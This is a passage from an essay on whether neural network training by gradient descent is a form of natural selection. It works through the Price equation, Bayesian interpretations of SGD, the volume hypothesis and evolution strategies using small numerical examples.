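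Even that test could not distinguish selection from learning, because it shows what a model has acquired but not how. A model that had learned the common patterns of a hundred human languages would probably also learn another human language more easily than one that broke those patterns. If the model learned both languages equally well, this would be evidence that it had not acquired anything like Universal Grammar, but evolution might not have produced Universal Grammar either.

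A successful language model is weak evidence about what children can learn without inborn grammar, because it is trained on vastly more text than a child hears and its architecture has its own biases. This wider conclusion about children does not depend on the prediction, or even on the claim that training is evolution.

### Dennett's argument that learning needs trial and error

A much older argument would make every successful learning process Darwinian at some level. In "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away", reprinted in his collection *Brainstorms*, Dennett (1981) defends a general version of the law of effect, the psychological principle that animals repeat actions that have brought them rewards. He accepts that the behaviourists' version explains too little, because people and some animals can choose a good action without having tried it before. But he thinks the behaviourists were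 right to insist on something like natural selection, since it does not presuppose the intelligence that psychology has to explain.

Dennett treats learning as a system redesigning itself and asks where the information for the new design comes from. If it all comes from outside, someone else has redesigned the system. If the old design already guaranteed the new one, the system has only carried out an existing plan. In every other case, the old design doesn't fully determine the new one, and the rest depends on something arbitrary, either a random event inside the system or whatever input happens to arrive. The result can be better than chance only if the system can reject unhelpful contributions. Dennett concludes that all genuine learning involves generate-and-test at one or more levels.

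He supports this by arguing that AI researchers are free to use any method that works, so a feature they cannot do without is probably necessary for intelligence in general. When he wrote the essay, generate-and-test was common in AI programs, and he could see no coherent alternative for programs that learn.

### Gradient descent as a counterexample

Pretraining appears to be such an alternative. The network's next state depends on its current weights, the training rule and the text that happens to come next. Dennett would count the text as an arbitrary contribution and look for the point at which the system accepts or rejects it. Gradient descent is selective in one sense, since a token that the model already predicts well changes the weights very little, while a surprising token changes them more. But the text is evidence from which the procedure calculates a new design, not a proposed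 design for the network to accept or reject. Dennett overlooks this possibility in his argument.

Animals provide a similar counterexample. Godfrey-Smith describes a circuit in which neurons A and B both connect to neuron C, but only A is strong enough at first to make C fire. If A and B respond to events that usually occur together, B will often be active when C fires. The connection from B to C then strengthens until B can make C fire by itself. The circuit has learned this association without trying any action or discarding any alternative. Godfrey-Smith accepts that natural selection produced this ability, but says that in doing so "it built not more selection but something else".

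One possible reply is that a gradient step is a suggestion from an excellent generator, which the tester always accepts. Dennett could point to his own remarks that the generator and the tester can divide the work unevenly, and that some people who produce ideas make so few bad suggestions that those who judge them are "virtual yes-men". But gradient descent also keeps steps that bring no improvement, as the two-weight example showed at a high learning rate. Since no step can fail this test, the test explains nothing about the result of training.

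In the other reply, which resembles Campbell's argument about guidance, Dennett holds that the generator's skill must itself ultimately come from generate-and-test. People used trial and error to find good architectures, loss functions and learning rates. They derived backpropagation from the rules of calculus, but Dennett would say that the mathematicians who discovered those rules had tried many ideas that failed.

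This reply may save the claim that all adaptive improvement ultimately *depends* on generate-and-test, but it does not save the stronger claim that all learning *is* generate-and-test, which is the one that would make a gradient step a form of selection. The reply also leaves most of what a model learns unexplained. Engineers chose the architecture, the loss and the learning rate, and they could write those choices down in a few pages. The model acquired the Dutch contraction rule from the text, through steps calculated from its errors, without engineers testing different versions of the rule and keeping the one that worked.

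Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits Dennett's thesis much better. Gradient descent is therefore a counterexample to his strong thesis when the model learns from text it is given, but not when it learns from scores for its own attempts.

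## What the Price equation shows about selection and gradient descent

There is also a mathematical argument for the Darwinian answer. Buckman argued that natural selection on average follows the gradient of fitness. If so, it might seem minor that training follows its own gradient without competing variants. The most general argument of this kind starts from an equation that George Price published in 1970.

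### The derivation

Suppose a population contains several types, each with a population share q and a trait value z. One generation later, each type's share is rq and its trait value is z + Δz, where r is the type's relative fitness and Δz is any difference in the trait between parents and their offspring. Let E be the population average, weighted by the types' original shares. The shares add up to one in both generations, so E(r) = 1.

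The mean trait was E(z) and is now E(rz) + E(rΔz), so it has changed by

E(rz) − E(z) + E(rΔz)

Because E(r) = 1, the first two terms equal E(rz) − E(r)E(z), which is the definition of the covariance of r and z. This gives the Price equation:

change in the mean trait = Cov(r, z) + E(rΔz)

*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner 2020) defines selection as the first term, the covariance, and transmission as the second. The covariance is positive when types with higher trait values leave more descendants than average. The transmission term contains every change that does not come from a change in shares, such as mutations that tend to go in one direction. The equation follows from the definitions of shares and averages alone, so it is true of any population, but it cannot be used to predict anything about a particular one without the fitnesses.

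Price also showed that the covariance equals the variance of the trait times the slope of the straight line that best fits fitness against the trait. This equality is exact even when the line fits badly. Gardner regards it as Darwin's argument in symbols, since selection then requires both variation in the trait and a correlation between the trait and fitness.

### Selection among four networks

The two-weight network's loss is (w1 − 3)² + (w2 + 1)². Suppose it has four equally common variants, each variant's fitness is 20 minus its loss, and copying is exact.

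| Weights | Loss | Fitness | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3) | 8.98 | 11.02 | 25% | 28.1% |
| (−0.3, 0.3) | 12.58 | 7.42 | 25% | 18.9% |
| (0.3, −0.3) | 7.78 | 12.22 | 25% | 31.1% |
| (−0.3, −0.3) | 11.38 | 8.62 | 25% | 21.9% |

The mean weights move from (0, 0) to about (0.055, −0.018). The slopes of the loss at (0, 0) are −6 and 2, so in the direction of steepest descent w1 rises by three units for every unit that w2 falls. The mean weights moved in exactly that direction, although nothing in the population calculated a gradient. Each weight has a variance of 0.09 and the mean fitness is 9.82, so this is the step that gradient descent would take with a learning rate of 0.09/9.82, or about 0.009.

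The two procedures soon give different results. If selection continues with exact copying, the variant (0.3, −0.3) makes up more than 99 per cent of the population after 45 generations, and the loss levels off at about 7.78. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 moves past all four variants in its first step and continues towards (3, −1). Without mutation, selection changes only the shares of existing variants, so it cannot move the population mean outside the square they form.

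Selection and gradient descent differ more when one of the weights does not vary. Suppose that w2 is 0 in all four variants, while w1 is still 0.3 in two of them and −0.3 in the other two. Selection moves the mean of w1 by about 0.054 but leaves w2 at 0, because a weight that is the same in every variant cannot covary with fitness. The loss still has a slope of 2 with respect to w2, so a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers w2 to −0.2. *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law of Algorithmic Learning* (Frank, 2025) makes the general point that a population with no variation in some direction cannot achieve the improvement available along the gradient in that direction.

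Selection can move a weight the wrong way. If the population contains only (0.3, 0.3) and (−0.3, −0.3), the first variant has the lower loss, and the mean moves to about (0.037, 0.037). The loss at the mean falls from 10 to about 9.86, but w2 rises when it should fall, because the variant with the better w1 also has the worse w2. A line fitted to fitness against w2 in this population would slope upwards, wrongly suggesting that raising w2 helps.

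Lehtonen and Otsuka (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory of continuous traits from a causal perspective*, warn against mistaking a correlation between a trait and fitness for an effect of the trait on fitness. In their example, rainfall determines both an animal's body weight and its fitness, so heavier animals are fitter even though making an animal heavier would not make it fitter. Backpropagation avoids this mistake because the slope it computes for each network weight is the effect of changing that weight while the others stay fixed.

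### The breeder's equation

Quantitative genetics, the study of traits such as height that vary by degrees, has its own equation for the response to selection, called the breeder's equation. As given in *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features*, it multiplies the selection differential by the heritability to obtain the change in a trait's mean from one generation to the next. The selection differential is how far selection shifts the mean among the parents, and the heritability is the proportion of the trait's variance that comes from the additive effects of genes. For example, if the fleeces in a flock average 4 kg, a breeder chooses parents whose fleeces average 5 kg, and the heritability is 0.4, then the next generation's fleeces should average 4.4 kg.

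*On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* lists the breeder's equation among several theorems that follow from the Price equation. In the flock, the selection term is 1 kg. The offspring of the chosen sheep inherit 0.4 of their parents' advantage, so the transmission term is −0.6 kg, and the two terms sum to 0.4 kg.

A version for several traits looks much more like gradient descent. In the form used by *The selection force weakens with age because ageing evolves*, each trait's mean changes by its genetic variance times the slope of fitness with respect to that trait, plus the effects of selection on any other traits that vary genetically with it. If the traits vary independently and with equal variance, the mean moves straight up the fitness gradient, and the variance acts as the learning rate.

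### A general law of improvement

Frank, an evolutionary biologist, extends this resemblance to most of the methods used in machine learning. His law is

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

where Δθ is the change in a list of traits or weights. The force f is the slope of performance with respect to each of them. The metric M is a matrix that stretches, shrinks or turns the force. The bias b covers systematic changes that the current force does not produce, and ξ is noise that averages to zero. The table shows how some familiar processes fit.

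| Process | Force | Metric | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Slopes of fitness fitted across the population | Variances and covariances of the traits | Systematic differences between parents and offspring | Chance |
| Newton's method | Exact gradient | Inverse of the curvature | None | None |
| SGD | Gradient | Learning rate, the same for every weight | None | Error from using a small batch |
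| Adam | Gradient | A separate scale for each weight | Momentum from earlier steps | Error from using a small batch |

Newton's method takes longer steps where the loss curves gently and shorter ones where it curves sharply. The toy loss has a curvature of 2 in each weight, so the method divides the slopes of −6 and 2 by 2 and moves from (0, 0) to the minimum at (3, −1) in one step. The method is impractical for a large network because the number of entries in the curvature matrix is the square of the number of weights.

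Adam, a widely used refinement of SGD, adjusts its steps with less computation. It keeps a running average of recent gradients, which gives it momentum, and divides each weight's step by a measure of how large that weight's recent gradients have been. If the slopes stayed at −6 and 2, Adam would eventually move both weights at the same speed.

In Frank's account, the product of metric and force recurs because the methods all solve the same problem, which is to gain as much performance as possible for a given distance moved. They differ in how distance is measured and where their information comes from. Frank also fits Bayesian updating into the law.

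### From a population to one network

The law comes from the Price equation, which describes populations, so it needs an extra step to cover a single network. Frank supposes that all the variants in a population converge toward their mean. In the limit, there is only one set of weights, and the slopes fitted across the population become the gradient at that point. The covariances shrink to zero, so another metric has to replace them.

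The four-variant example shows how much this replacement matters. When the variants are 0.3 from zero in each weight, one generation of selection raises the mean of w1 by 0.055. When they are 0.03 from zero, the rise is only about 0.00054, and at zero there is no rise at all. As the variation shrinks, the change keeps the same direction but its size falls to zero. Gradient descent still changes the weights at this limit because a learning rate chosen by an engineer takes the place of the variance.

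Lehtonen and Otsuka's derivation is similar but does not make the replacement. They assume a very large population, small differences between individuals and faithful inheritance, and find that the mean changes by approximately the variance times the slope of fitness, divided by mean fitness. The variance cannot be negative, so the slope alone determines the direction of change. But the variance remains in the formula, so the mean does not change if the variance is zero.

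According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, Price told the biologist W. D. Hamilton in August 1973 that his equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not distinguish selection pressure from the properties of the population. In the four-variant example, the slope is the selection pressure and the variance is a property of the population. Gradient descent has an equivalent of the slope but not of the variance.

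If we apply the original Price equation to the training run itself, the entire change falls in the transmission term. The population is a single network, which has a share of 1 before and after each step, so its relative fitness is 1 and the covariance is zero. Fernando and colleagues include "externally imposed instructed changes" in the transmission term, which agrees with the older contrast between selection and instruction.

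The same equation can also separate selection from gradient descent when they occur together. Frank describes methods that train many networks by gradient steps and occasionally replace a weak network with a copy of a strong one. Suppose selection acts on the four variants as before, and every copy then takes one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1. The mean of w1 rises by about 0.644, of which selection contributes 0.055 and the gradient steps 0.589.

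Frank's law does not preserve this distinction, because it puts the gradient of a single network in the Mf term, which it also uses for selection. He defends this by arguing that the force, metric, bias and noise are enough to calculate how far the weights move, whether or not there was a population. That is true, but it also means the law cannot be used to tell whether there was one.

He also suggests that the noise in SGD can create something like a population over time. A network that wanders around a region passes through many settings, which could be treated statistically as a population. However, the settings do not coexist, and a good one leaves no extra copies.

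### Running the equation forward

Fernando and colleagues complain that the Price equation gives no procedure. In precise terms, the equation is "dynamically insufficient", meaning that the change it gives for one generation does not contain enough information to work out the next. In the two-weight example, a population with a mean of (0, 0) could consist of four equally common variants, or of only (0.3, 0.3) and (−0.3, −0.3). The first population moves to (0.055, −0.018) and the second to (0.037, 0.037). Working out later generations requires the full distribution of types or a rule for how the variances and covariances change.

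Extra assumptions can supply the missing information. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* gives the simplest case, a population with two types, where the mean determines the share of each. For a trait that varies continuously, it is enough to assume a normal distribution and track its mean and variance. These assumptions come from a model of the particular population, not from the Price equation.

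Frank (2012) had already replied to such objections, writing that controversies over dynamics have nothing to do with the equation itself, which merely expresses total evolutionary change in another form, and that the critics simply prefer concrete analysis to abstract. This is a fair defence of the equation, but it weakens the case for using it to decide how training works. Gradient descent is a procedure that can run forward from the current weights and the next batch. In his later paper, Frank draws much the same contrast between the Price equation, which is used to infer the rule of change from the states before and after, and most learning algorithms, which start with a state and a rule and calculate what comes next.

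### What a shared form proves

Frank calls his law "universal", but he also says it is "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts", not an empirical hypothesis. A description that fits every process of improvement cannot be evidence that two of them work in the same way. *The problem with the price equation* (2020) argues that this generality has a drawback, because the equation's terms become meaningless without assumptions about the population. The argument here doesn't require that stronger claim. The terms had a clear meaning in the four-variant example because it specified the variants, their fitnesses and how they were copied.

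The same equation can describe two different kinds of process. Felce, Liorsdóttir and Pachter (2023), in *The virial theorem and the Price equation*, show that the Price equation, averaged over time, is identical to a form of the virial theorem, which physicists use to relate the motion of particles to the forces on them. The virial theorem applies to particles in a gas, but those particles don't evolve by natural selection.

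Even within evolutionary biology, two formulas of the same shape can describe different sources of change. *Frequency‐dependent two‐sex models* compares the breeder's equation for several traits with the "canonical equation" that biologists use for evolution by repeated small mutations. Both multiply a slope of fitness by a matrix of variances and covariances. In the breeder's equation the matrix describes variation that the population already has, while in the canonical equation it describes the mutations that keep arising.

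Gardner writes that "not every covariance admits a selection interpretation". By his criterion, one of the two quantities must be a fitness, meaning a factor by which something's share of a whole grows or shrinks, and the shares must add up to one. It must also be possible to identify the units of selection and the set they belong to. The covariance matrix of the errors that small batches introduce into the gradient is not a selection covariance, because the errors are not shares of anything.

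Shared mathematics can nevertheless reveal that two theories describe the same process. Gardner's best example is the long argument over whether altruism evolves because it helps relatives (kin selection) or because it helps groups (group selection). The Price equation showed that the two theories divide the same covariance in different ways, so they largely did not conflict. But both theories described the same animals and the same births and deaths. Natural selection and gradient descent do not share a population, so the equation they share cannot show that they are the same process.

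The Price equation can carry results from one field to the other. For example, the expected gain from a small step is the force times the metric times the force again, which is never negative for the kinds of metric in the table. This is why the population that moved w2 the wrong way still improved overall. The same guarantee applies to any optimiser that follows the exact gradient with a suitable metric and small enough steps.

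Another example is CMA-ES, a search method modelled on evolution that samples variants around a central point and moves towards the better ones. Strong selection in nature uses up the variation it depends on. According to Frank, CMA-ES is designed to maintain variation, and its covariance matrix usually approximates the inverse curvature that Newton's method calculates. He hopes that methods for estimating curvature will help biologists understand evolution.

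Results that depend only on slopes and metrics can transfer in this way. A single training run has no population of competing variants, so results about which variants were present at the start, how they competed or when variation ran out cannot be transferred to it.

The analysis changes if the units are a model's possible outputs instead of whole networks, because the outputs' probabilities add up to one and training raises some at the expense of others. Fernando and colleagues say that Price's equation applies whenever a trait covaries with the probability that it will occur again, which is close to a law of effect for rewarded behaviour. Pretraining and reward-based fine-tuning both meet Gardner's condition when outputs are the units, although pretraining does not score the model's own attempts.

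## Natural selection and gradient descent as Bayesian inference

Shares of a population behave much like probabilities, since both add up to one. This gives natural selection a close mathematical connection to Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Some researchers argue that stochastic gradient descent also approximately follows Bayes's rule. If both connections hold, selection and gradient descent might be two ways of doing the same inference.

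### Bayes's rule and the replicator equation

Suppose there are three hypotheses about a box of balls: 20, 40 or 80 per cent of them are red. Their prior (starting) probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Someone then draws a red ball. The likelihood of each hypothesis is the probability of drawing a red ball if that hypothesis is true, so the likelihoods are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Bayes's rule multiplies each prior probability by its likelihood, which gives 0.10, 0.12 and 0.16, and divides each product by their total, 0.38. The results, called the posterior probabilities, are about 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42.

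Now suppose that a culture of 100 bacteria contains three strains in the same proportions, and that 20, 40 and 80 per cent of them survive a dose of antibiotic. The survivors number 10, 12 and 16, or 38 in all, so the strains' new shares are again about 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42. Biologists call this calculation the discrete replicator equation:

new share = old share × fitness / mean fitness

| Bayes's rule | Replicator equation | Values in the example |
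|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of a hypothesis | Share of a type before selection | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Likelihood | Fitness | 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 |
| Overall probability of the evidence | Mean fitness | 0.38 |
| Posterior probability | Share of a type after selection | 0.26, 0.32, 0.42 |

Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, sets out this correspondence term by term. Shalizi (2009) found it independently in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) credits both and cites later work by Czégel and colleagues. In the continuous-time replicator equation, the logarithm of a type's share changes at a rate equal to its fitness minus the mean fitness, so a type with average fitness keeps its share.

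The match is exact, but it covers only part of evolution. Both rules work by multiplication, so a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero, just as a strain absent from the culture cannot survive the dose. Mutation can add new types to a population, but Bayes's rule never adds a hypothesis. Szilágyi and colleagues think Bayesian theories of the mind are missing a source of new hypotheses, and they suggest that evolution among patterns of neural activity could provide one.

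The identity also omits drift, which is random change in shares. In a culture of only ten bacteria, two would belong to the hardiest strain, and there is a 4 per cent chance that both would die. The replicator equation leaves out drift because it describes a population large enough for such chance deaths to average out.

Finally, an organism's fitness can depend on which other types are common. If one strain releases an enzyme that destroys the antibiotic, all the strains survive better when that strain is abundant. Harper treats Bayesian inference as a special case of the replicator equation because the likelihood of a hypothesis about the box does not depend on how probable the other hypotheses are. Training on a fixed dataset resembles this special case, since the loss of one weight setting does not depend on any other setting.

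Harper also argues that some well-known theorems about selection are facts of mathematics and statistics that happen to model evolution. This limits what we can conclude from the identity, as with the Price equation. A person can apply Bayes's rule to the box with pencil and paper without anything reproducing or dying.

### What the hypotheses would be in training

Applying Bayes's rule to training requires a choice of hypotheses. In reward-based fine-tuning, they could be the possible answers to a prompt. This training usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. To balance reward and penalty optimally, the model would multiply each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescale the probabilities to add up to one. With original probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and factors of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the outcome is the same as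 for the bacteria. The ideal result of fine-tuning is therefore one replicator step over answers, although actual training only approaches it through many gradient steps.

In pretraining, the natural hypotheses are weight settings. The prior is the distribution from which engineers draw the random starting weights. The likelihood of a setting is the probability that a network with those weights assigns to the whole training text. The next-token loss is a negative logarithm of probability, so a low total loss means a high likelihood. A full Bayesian learner would keep a probability for every possible setting and revise them all as it read. Unlike an ordinary training run, some systems do this on a small scale by keeping a population of several predictors and reducing the influence of those that predict badly. Shalizi notes that almost all his results would carry over to these systems.

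A single run could still resemble a random draw from the posterior. If the posterior gave three settings probabilities of 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42, then about 26 of 100 independent runs should end at the first. The simplest way to make such a draw is "guess and check", a pure form of generate-and-test in which a computer tries random weights until a set fits the training data. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, explain that the first network to pass is exactly one draw from the posterior, given that the data have been fitted. If SGD finds the same networks as often as guess and check does, its results look like those of filtering random networks.

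### Adding noise to gradient descent

Plain gradient descent is a poor sampler because it goes to the bottom of whichever valley it is in. Langevin dynamics, a method from physics, corrects this by adding a random push to each step. Suppose the total loss for the first weight of the two-weight network, including the prior, is (w1 − 3)². The posterior is then a bell curve centred on 3 with a variance of 0.5. Gradient descent with small steps ends at 3 on every run, so its results have no spread. If each step instead covers a tenth of the distance to 3 and then adds a random number with a variance of 0.1, the weight never settles, and over a long run its positions have a mean of 3 and a variance of about 0.53. With smaller steps and correspondingly smaller pushes, the variance approaches 0.5.

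*A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) derives the same kind of result for a two-layer network. In the long run, the weights follow a Bayesian posterior whose prior depends on the weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. This guarantee depends on the noise being the right size and equally strong in every direction and at every setting of the weights. Nobody controls the batch noise in SGD this way. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, state that SGD would behave like Langevin dynamics if its noise met these conditions. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026), which relies on Langevin dynamics, acknowledges that real batch noise has more structure than its theory assumes.

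Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, studied ordinary SGD with a constant learning rate and no added noise. Such a run keeps bouncing around a minimum once it gets close. They assumed that the batch noise follows a bell curve, that its strength and shape stay the same throughout the region around the minimum, that the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and that the loss is shaped like a bowl that curves upwards in every direction. Under these assumptions, the weights form a bell-shaped cloud around the minimum, and either doubling the learning rate or halving the batch size doubles the cloud's variance.

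This cloud matches the posterior best when the learning rate is twice the batch size, divided by the number of training examples and by the average variance of the gradient from one example to another. With batches of 32, a million examples and an average variance of 1, the best rate is 0.000064. A rate of 0.01 would make the cloud's variance about 156 times larger. Even the best single rate generally leaves the cloud with the wrong shape. An exact match requires rescaling the steps according to the noise in each direction, which is impractical for a large network for the same reason that Newton's method is.

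Mandt and colleagues illustrate the match with linear and logistic regression, which are much simpler than neural networks. They also say that their assumptions often fail during the early search for a minimum, when little can be said in general about the algorithm's behaviour. This is a serious limit because a neural network has many minima, and the early search largely determines which one a run ends up near. Noise may then take an extremely long time to carry the weights over a high barrier to another minimum. Their result therefore describes how a run fluctuates around its minimum better than it explains why the run arrived there.

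In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which some regions are harder to reach than others. They find that, under reasonable settings, SGD's local distribution is a "tempered" posterior (one that weighs the data more or less heavily than Bayes's rule does), adjusted for which regions are accessible.

### How often SGD finds each function

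Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the idea on whole training runs. Many weight settings make a network behave identically, so they compared behaviour instead of weights. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned from 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They defined the network's "function" as the list of labels it gave to 100 test images, out of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) possible lists.

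They trained the network a million times from new random weights, stopped each run once it had classified every training image correctly, and counted how often each list occurred. Guess and check would have been infeasible with 10,000 images, so they estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process, a mathematical model of an infinitely wide random network, and drew a million samples from that estimate.

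The two methods agreed closely. SGD mislabelled 1.88 per cent of the test images on average, and the Bayesian samples 1.61 per cent. The two methods had 913 lists in common, which accounted for 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the Bayesian samples. For the most frequent lists, the two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten, while an average list had a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. A few dozen lists made up 90 per cent of the results of both methods. Mingard and colleagues also found strong correlations for networks that classified pictures of clothing and film reviews, and for several variants of SGD.

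They concluded that a network's architecture, rather than the way SGD searches, is the main reason networks generalise, meaning they do well on examples they have not been trained on. Simple functions occupy far more of weight space than complicated ones, so both random sampling and SGD tend to find simple functions.

Some of their own results show that the training method matters too. When they randomised a fifth of the training labels, the gradient-trained networks mislabelled 13.4 per cent of the test images and the Bayesian samples only 5.8 per cent. The lists that both methods found still made up 99.3 per cent of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3 per cent of the probability under gradient training. In another experiment, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the error from 1.13 to 2.67 per cent. The posterior cannot explain this difference, because it depends on the prior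 and the data, not the batch size.

Mingard and colleagues explain the agreement by comparing the region of weights that produce a given function with the function's basin of attraction, which is the region of starting weights from which training leads to that function. They argue that if the first region varies enormously in size between functions, the second should vary with it.

A network with one weight shows why this need not happen. Suppose the starting weight is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10, and the network fits the data perfectly from 1 to 2, where it computes function A, and from 6 to 9, where it computes function B. Guess and check returns A a quarter of the time. Gradient descent moves downhill from its starting point, so its results depend on where the ridge between the two regions lies. It finds A in 40 per cent of runs if the ridge is at 4 and in 55 per cent if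 the ridge is at 5.5, even though the regions that fit the data are the same. It is reasonable to expect the argument of Mingard and colleagues to hold for real networks, but it needs evidence from each kind of network.

They also suggest a comparison with the "arrival of the frequent" in evolution. Many different RNA sequences fold into the same shape, and evolution tends to reach a shape with a probability roughly proportional to the share of sequences that produce it. If SGD behaves similarly, both it and evolution tend to find common solutions first. But this tendency comes from which variants arise, before selection acts on them, so it is weak support for calling training a form of selection.

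### Later tests of the volume hypothesis

The debate now centres on the "volume hypothesis", which Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2022. It holds that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy much more space than the rest. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains that the differences in volume can be huge because a minimum twice as flat along each of N weights occupies 2ᴺ times the volume, or about 10³⁰ times with only 100 weights.

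Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, ran guess and check, which draws random networks until one fits the training data. Random networks rarely fit many examples, so the experiments used at most 32 training examples and two classes. SGD generalised better than guess and check. According to Alexander and colleagues, widening the networks improved SGD's results but not those of guess and check.

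Alexander and colleagues then proved that the training method can matter, using matrix factorisation, a simplified model in which a product of weight matrices must reconstruct a hidden matrix from a few measurements. As the weight matrices become wider, guess and check gets worse, until it does no better than a random network chosen without looking at the data. Under somewhat narrower assumptions, guess and check improves as the number of matrices grows and eventually becomes perfect. Gradient descent generalised well throughout their experiments. Guess and check therefore cannot explain the success of gradient descent when the matrices are wide, but it might when there are many of them.

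The amount of data also matters. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) note that Peleg and Hein used very small training sets, whereas a study by Yang and colleagues that supported the hypothesis used larger ones. They tested training sets of intermediate size on networks of about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, nearly all of which could only be +1 or −1. Guess and check was impractical even for these networks, so they used a technique from statistical physics to estimate how many possible networks reach each combination of training and test accuracy. SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the number of training images rose from 30 to 300 to 600. This fits the earlier finding by Mingard and colleagues that agreement became closer as the number of images rose from 1,000 to 20,000.

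Larger datasets may therefore make the outcome of SGD look more like filtering, but extending the trend from small image classifiers to language models would be risky. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) think it "likely false" that training real networks samples from the Bayesian posterior. Langevin dynamics would do so in principle, but only over unrealistically long runs. They prefer a weaker hypothesis, in which the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the volume of the whole basin that leads to it. In the one-weight example, this hypothesis gives A a 40 per cent chance, as gradient descent does, whereas guess and check gives it 25 per cent. That match makes the hypothesis more plausible, but it no longer describes a filter, because it counts starting weights that do not fit the data until training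 changes them.

Researchers can also select among training runs. In *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), networks trained with Adam agree with a Bayesian theory partly because the researchers discarded runs that got stuck at poor minima. This selection acts on finished runs, not on anything inside them.

### Why the same results can come from different processes

Even if future work showed that SGD finds every function exactly as often as the posterior predicts, this would not show that training filters random networks, because different procedures can produce the same distribution of results. For example, one way to pick random points in a circle is to pick them in the square around it and discard those that fall outside the circle, about 21 per cent of the total. Another is to calculate each point from a random angle and a suitably chosen random distance from the centre, without discarding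 any. Both methods spread points evenly over the circle, so nobody could tell from the points which method had produced them.

The same is true of samplers for neural networks. Langevin dynamics follows the gradient with added noise. Other methods make random changes to the weights and accept or reject each one. Both can sample the same posterior. Frank's law also covers Langevin search, so we cannot use it to tell the two kinds of sampler apart either.

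The processes differ greatly in how much searching they require. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the chance of drawing random weights that behave almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small trained language model, is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. Finding any network that predicts text equally well would take fewer guesses, but guess and check would still be impractical for training a language model. Gradient descent produced Pythia 31M without generating and rejecting random networks on anything like that scale.

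Guess and check keeps a network only if its random initial weights already fit the data, and it leaves those weights unchanged. Pretraining starts from a network that predicts text no better than chance, which any useful filter would reject, and changes its weights until it predicts well.

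## Training the same network by mutation and by gradient

Engineers can train the same network by following gradients or by mutating its weights at random and scoring the results. This lets them directly compare calculating a direction of improvement with finding one by trial.

### Answers, scores and survival

Suppose a learner has to translate "dog" into French. One teacher might give the answer, *chien*. Another might only mark attempts right or wrong, so a learner who writes *chat* finds out that it is wrong but not what to write instead. Natural selection provides even less information, because an animal makes many choices in its life and its number of offspring does not show which choices were good.

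Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether learning could occur with only natural selection as feedback. In their simulated world, learning and evolution together were more successful than either alone at producing populations that survived. *Learning and evolution* suggests that the combination might help because each life provides evolution with only one value, whereas an animal's senses supply information all the time. That information shows only indirectly how well the animal is doing, but evolution may produce ways of turning it into reward or teaching signals inside the animal.

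Black-box feedback is a score for an attempt, with no information about how to improve it. A differentiable loss is a formula whose slopes backpropagation can calculate. The two-weight loss can be used as either. A procedure that has the formula can calculate the slopes at (0, 0), which are −6 and 2, while a procedure that can only submit weights and receive a loss has to try different weights. Pretraining has a differentiable loss, but a program that checks whether a model's answer is correct gives only black-box feedback.

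### Estimating a gradient from scores

Evolution strategies are methods that estimate a gradient from scores alone. At each step, the computer makes many copies of the network, adds a different random mutation to the weights of each copy, and scores them all. It multiplies each mutation by the improvement it brought, averages the products, and moves the original network in the resulting direction. Divided by the variance of the mutations, this average is an estimate of the downhill direction:

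estimate = average of (drop in loss × mutation) / variance of the mutations

The four variants used for the Price calculation can serve as the mutated copies. The original network is at (0, 0), where the loss is 10.

| Mutation | Loss | Drop in loss | Drop × mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3) | 8.98 | 1.02 | (0.306, 0.306) |
| (−0.3, 0.3) | 12.58 | −2.58 | (0.774, −0.774) |
| (0.3, −0.3) | 7.78 | 2.22 | (0.666, −0.666) |
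| (−0.3, −0.3) | 11.38 | −1.38 | (0.414, 0.414) |

The last column averages (0.54, −0.18). Dividing by the variance of 0.09 gives (6, −2), exactly the downhill direction that backpropagation would calculate. The harmful mutations also helped, because multiplying a mutation by a negative drop in loss reverses it. The two variants that made the loss worse supplied more than half of the estimate for w1.

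The estimate is still exact if the mutations are ten times larger. The variants at (±3, ±3) have losses of 16, 52, 4 and 40, so three of the four are worse than the original network, but the same calculation still gives (6, −2). *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) proves that for any quadratic loss the average estimate equals the gradient, whatever the size of the mutations. A real network's loss is only approximately quadratic, and only over short distances, so large mutations generally give a different direction from the gradient.

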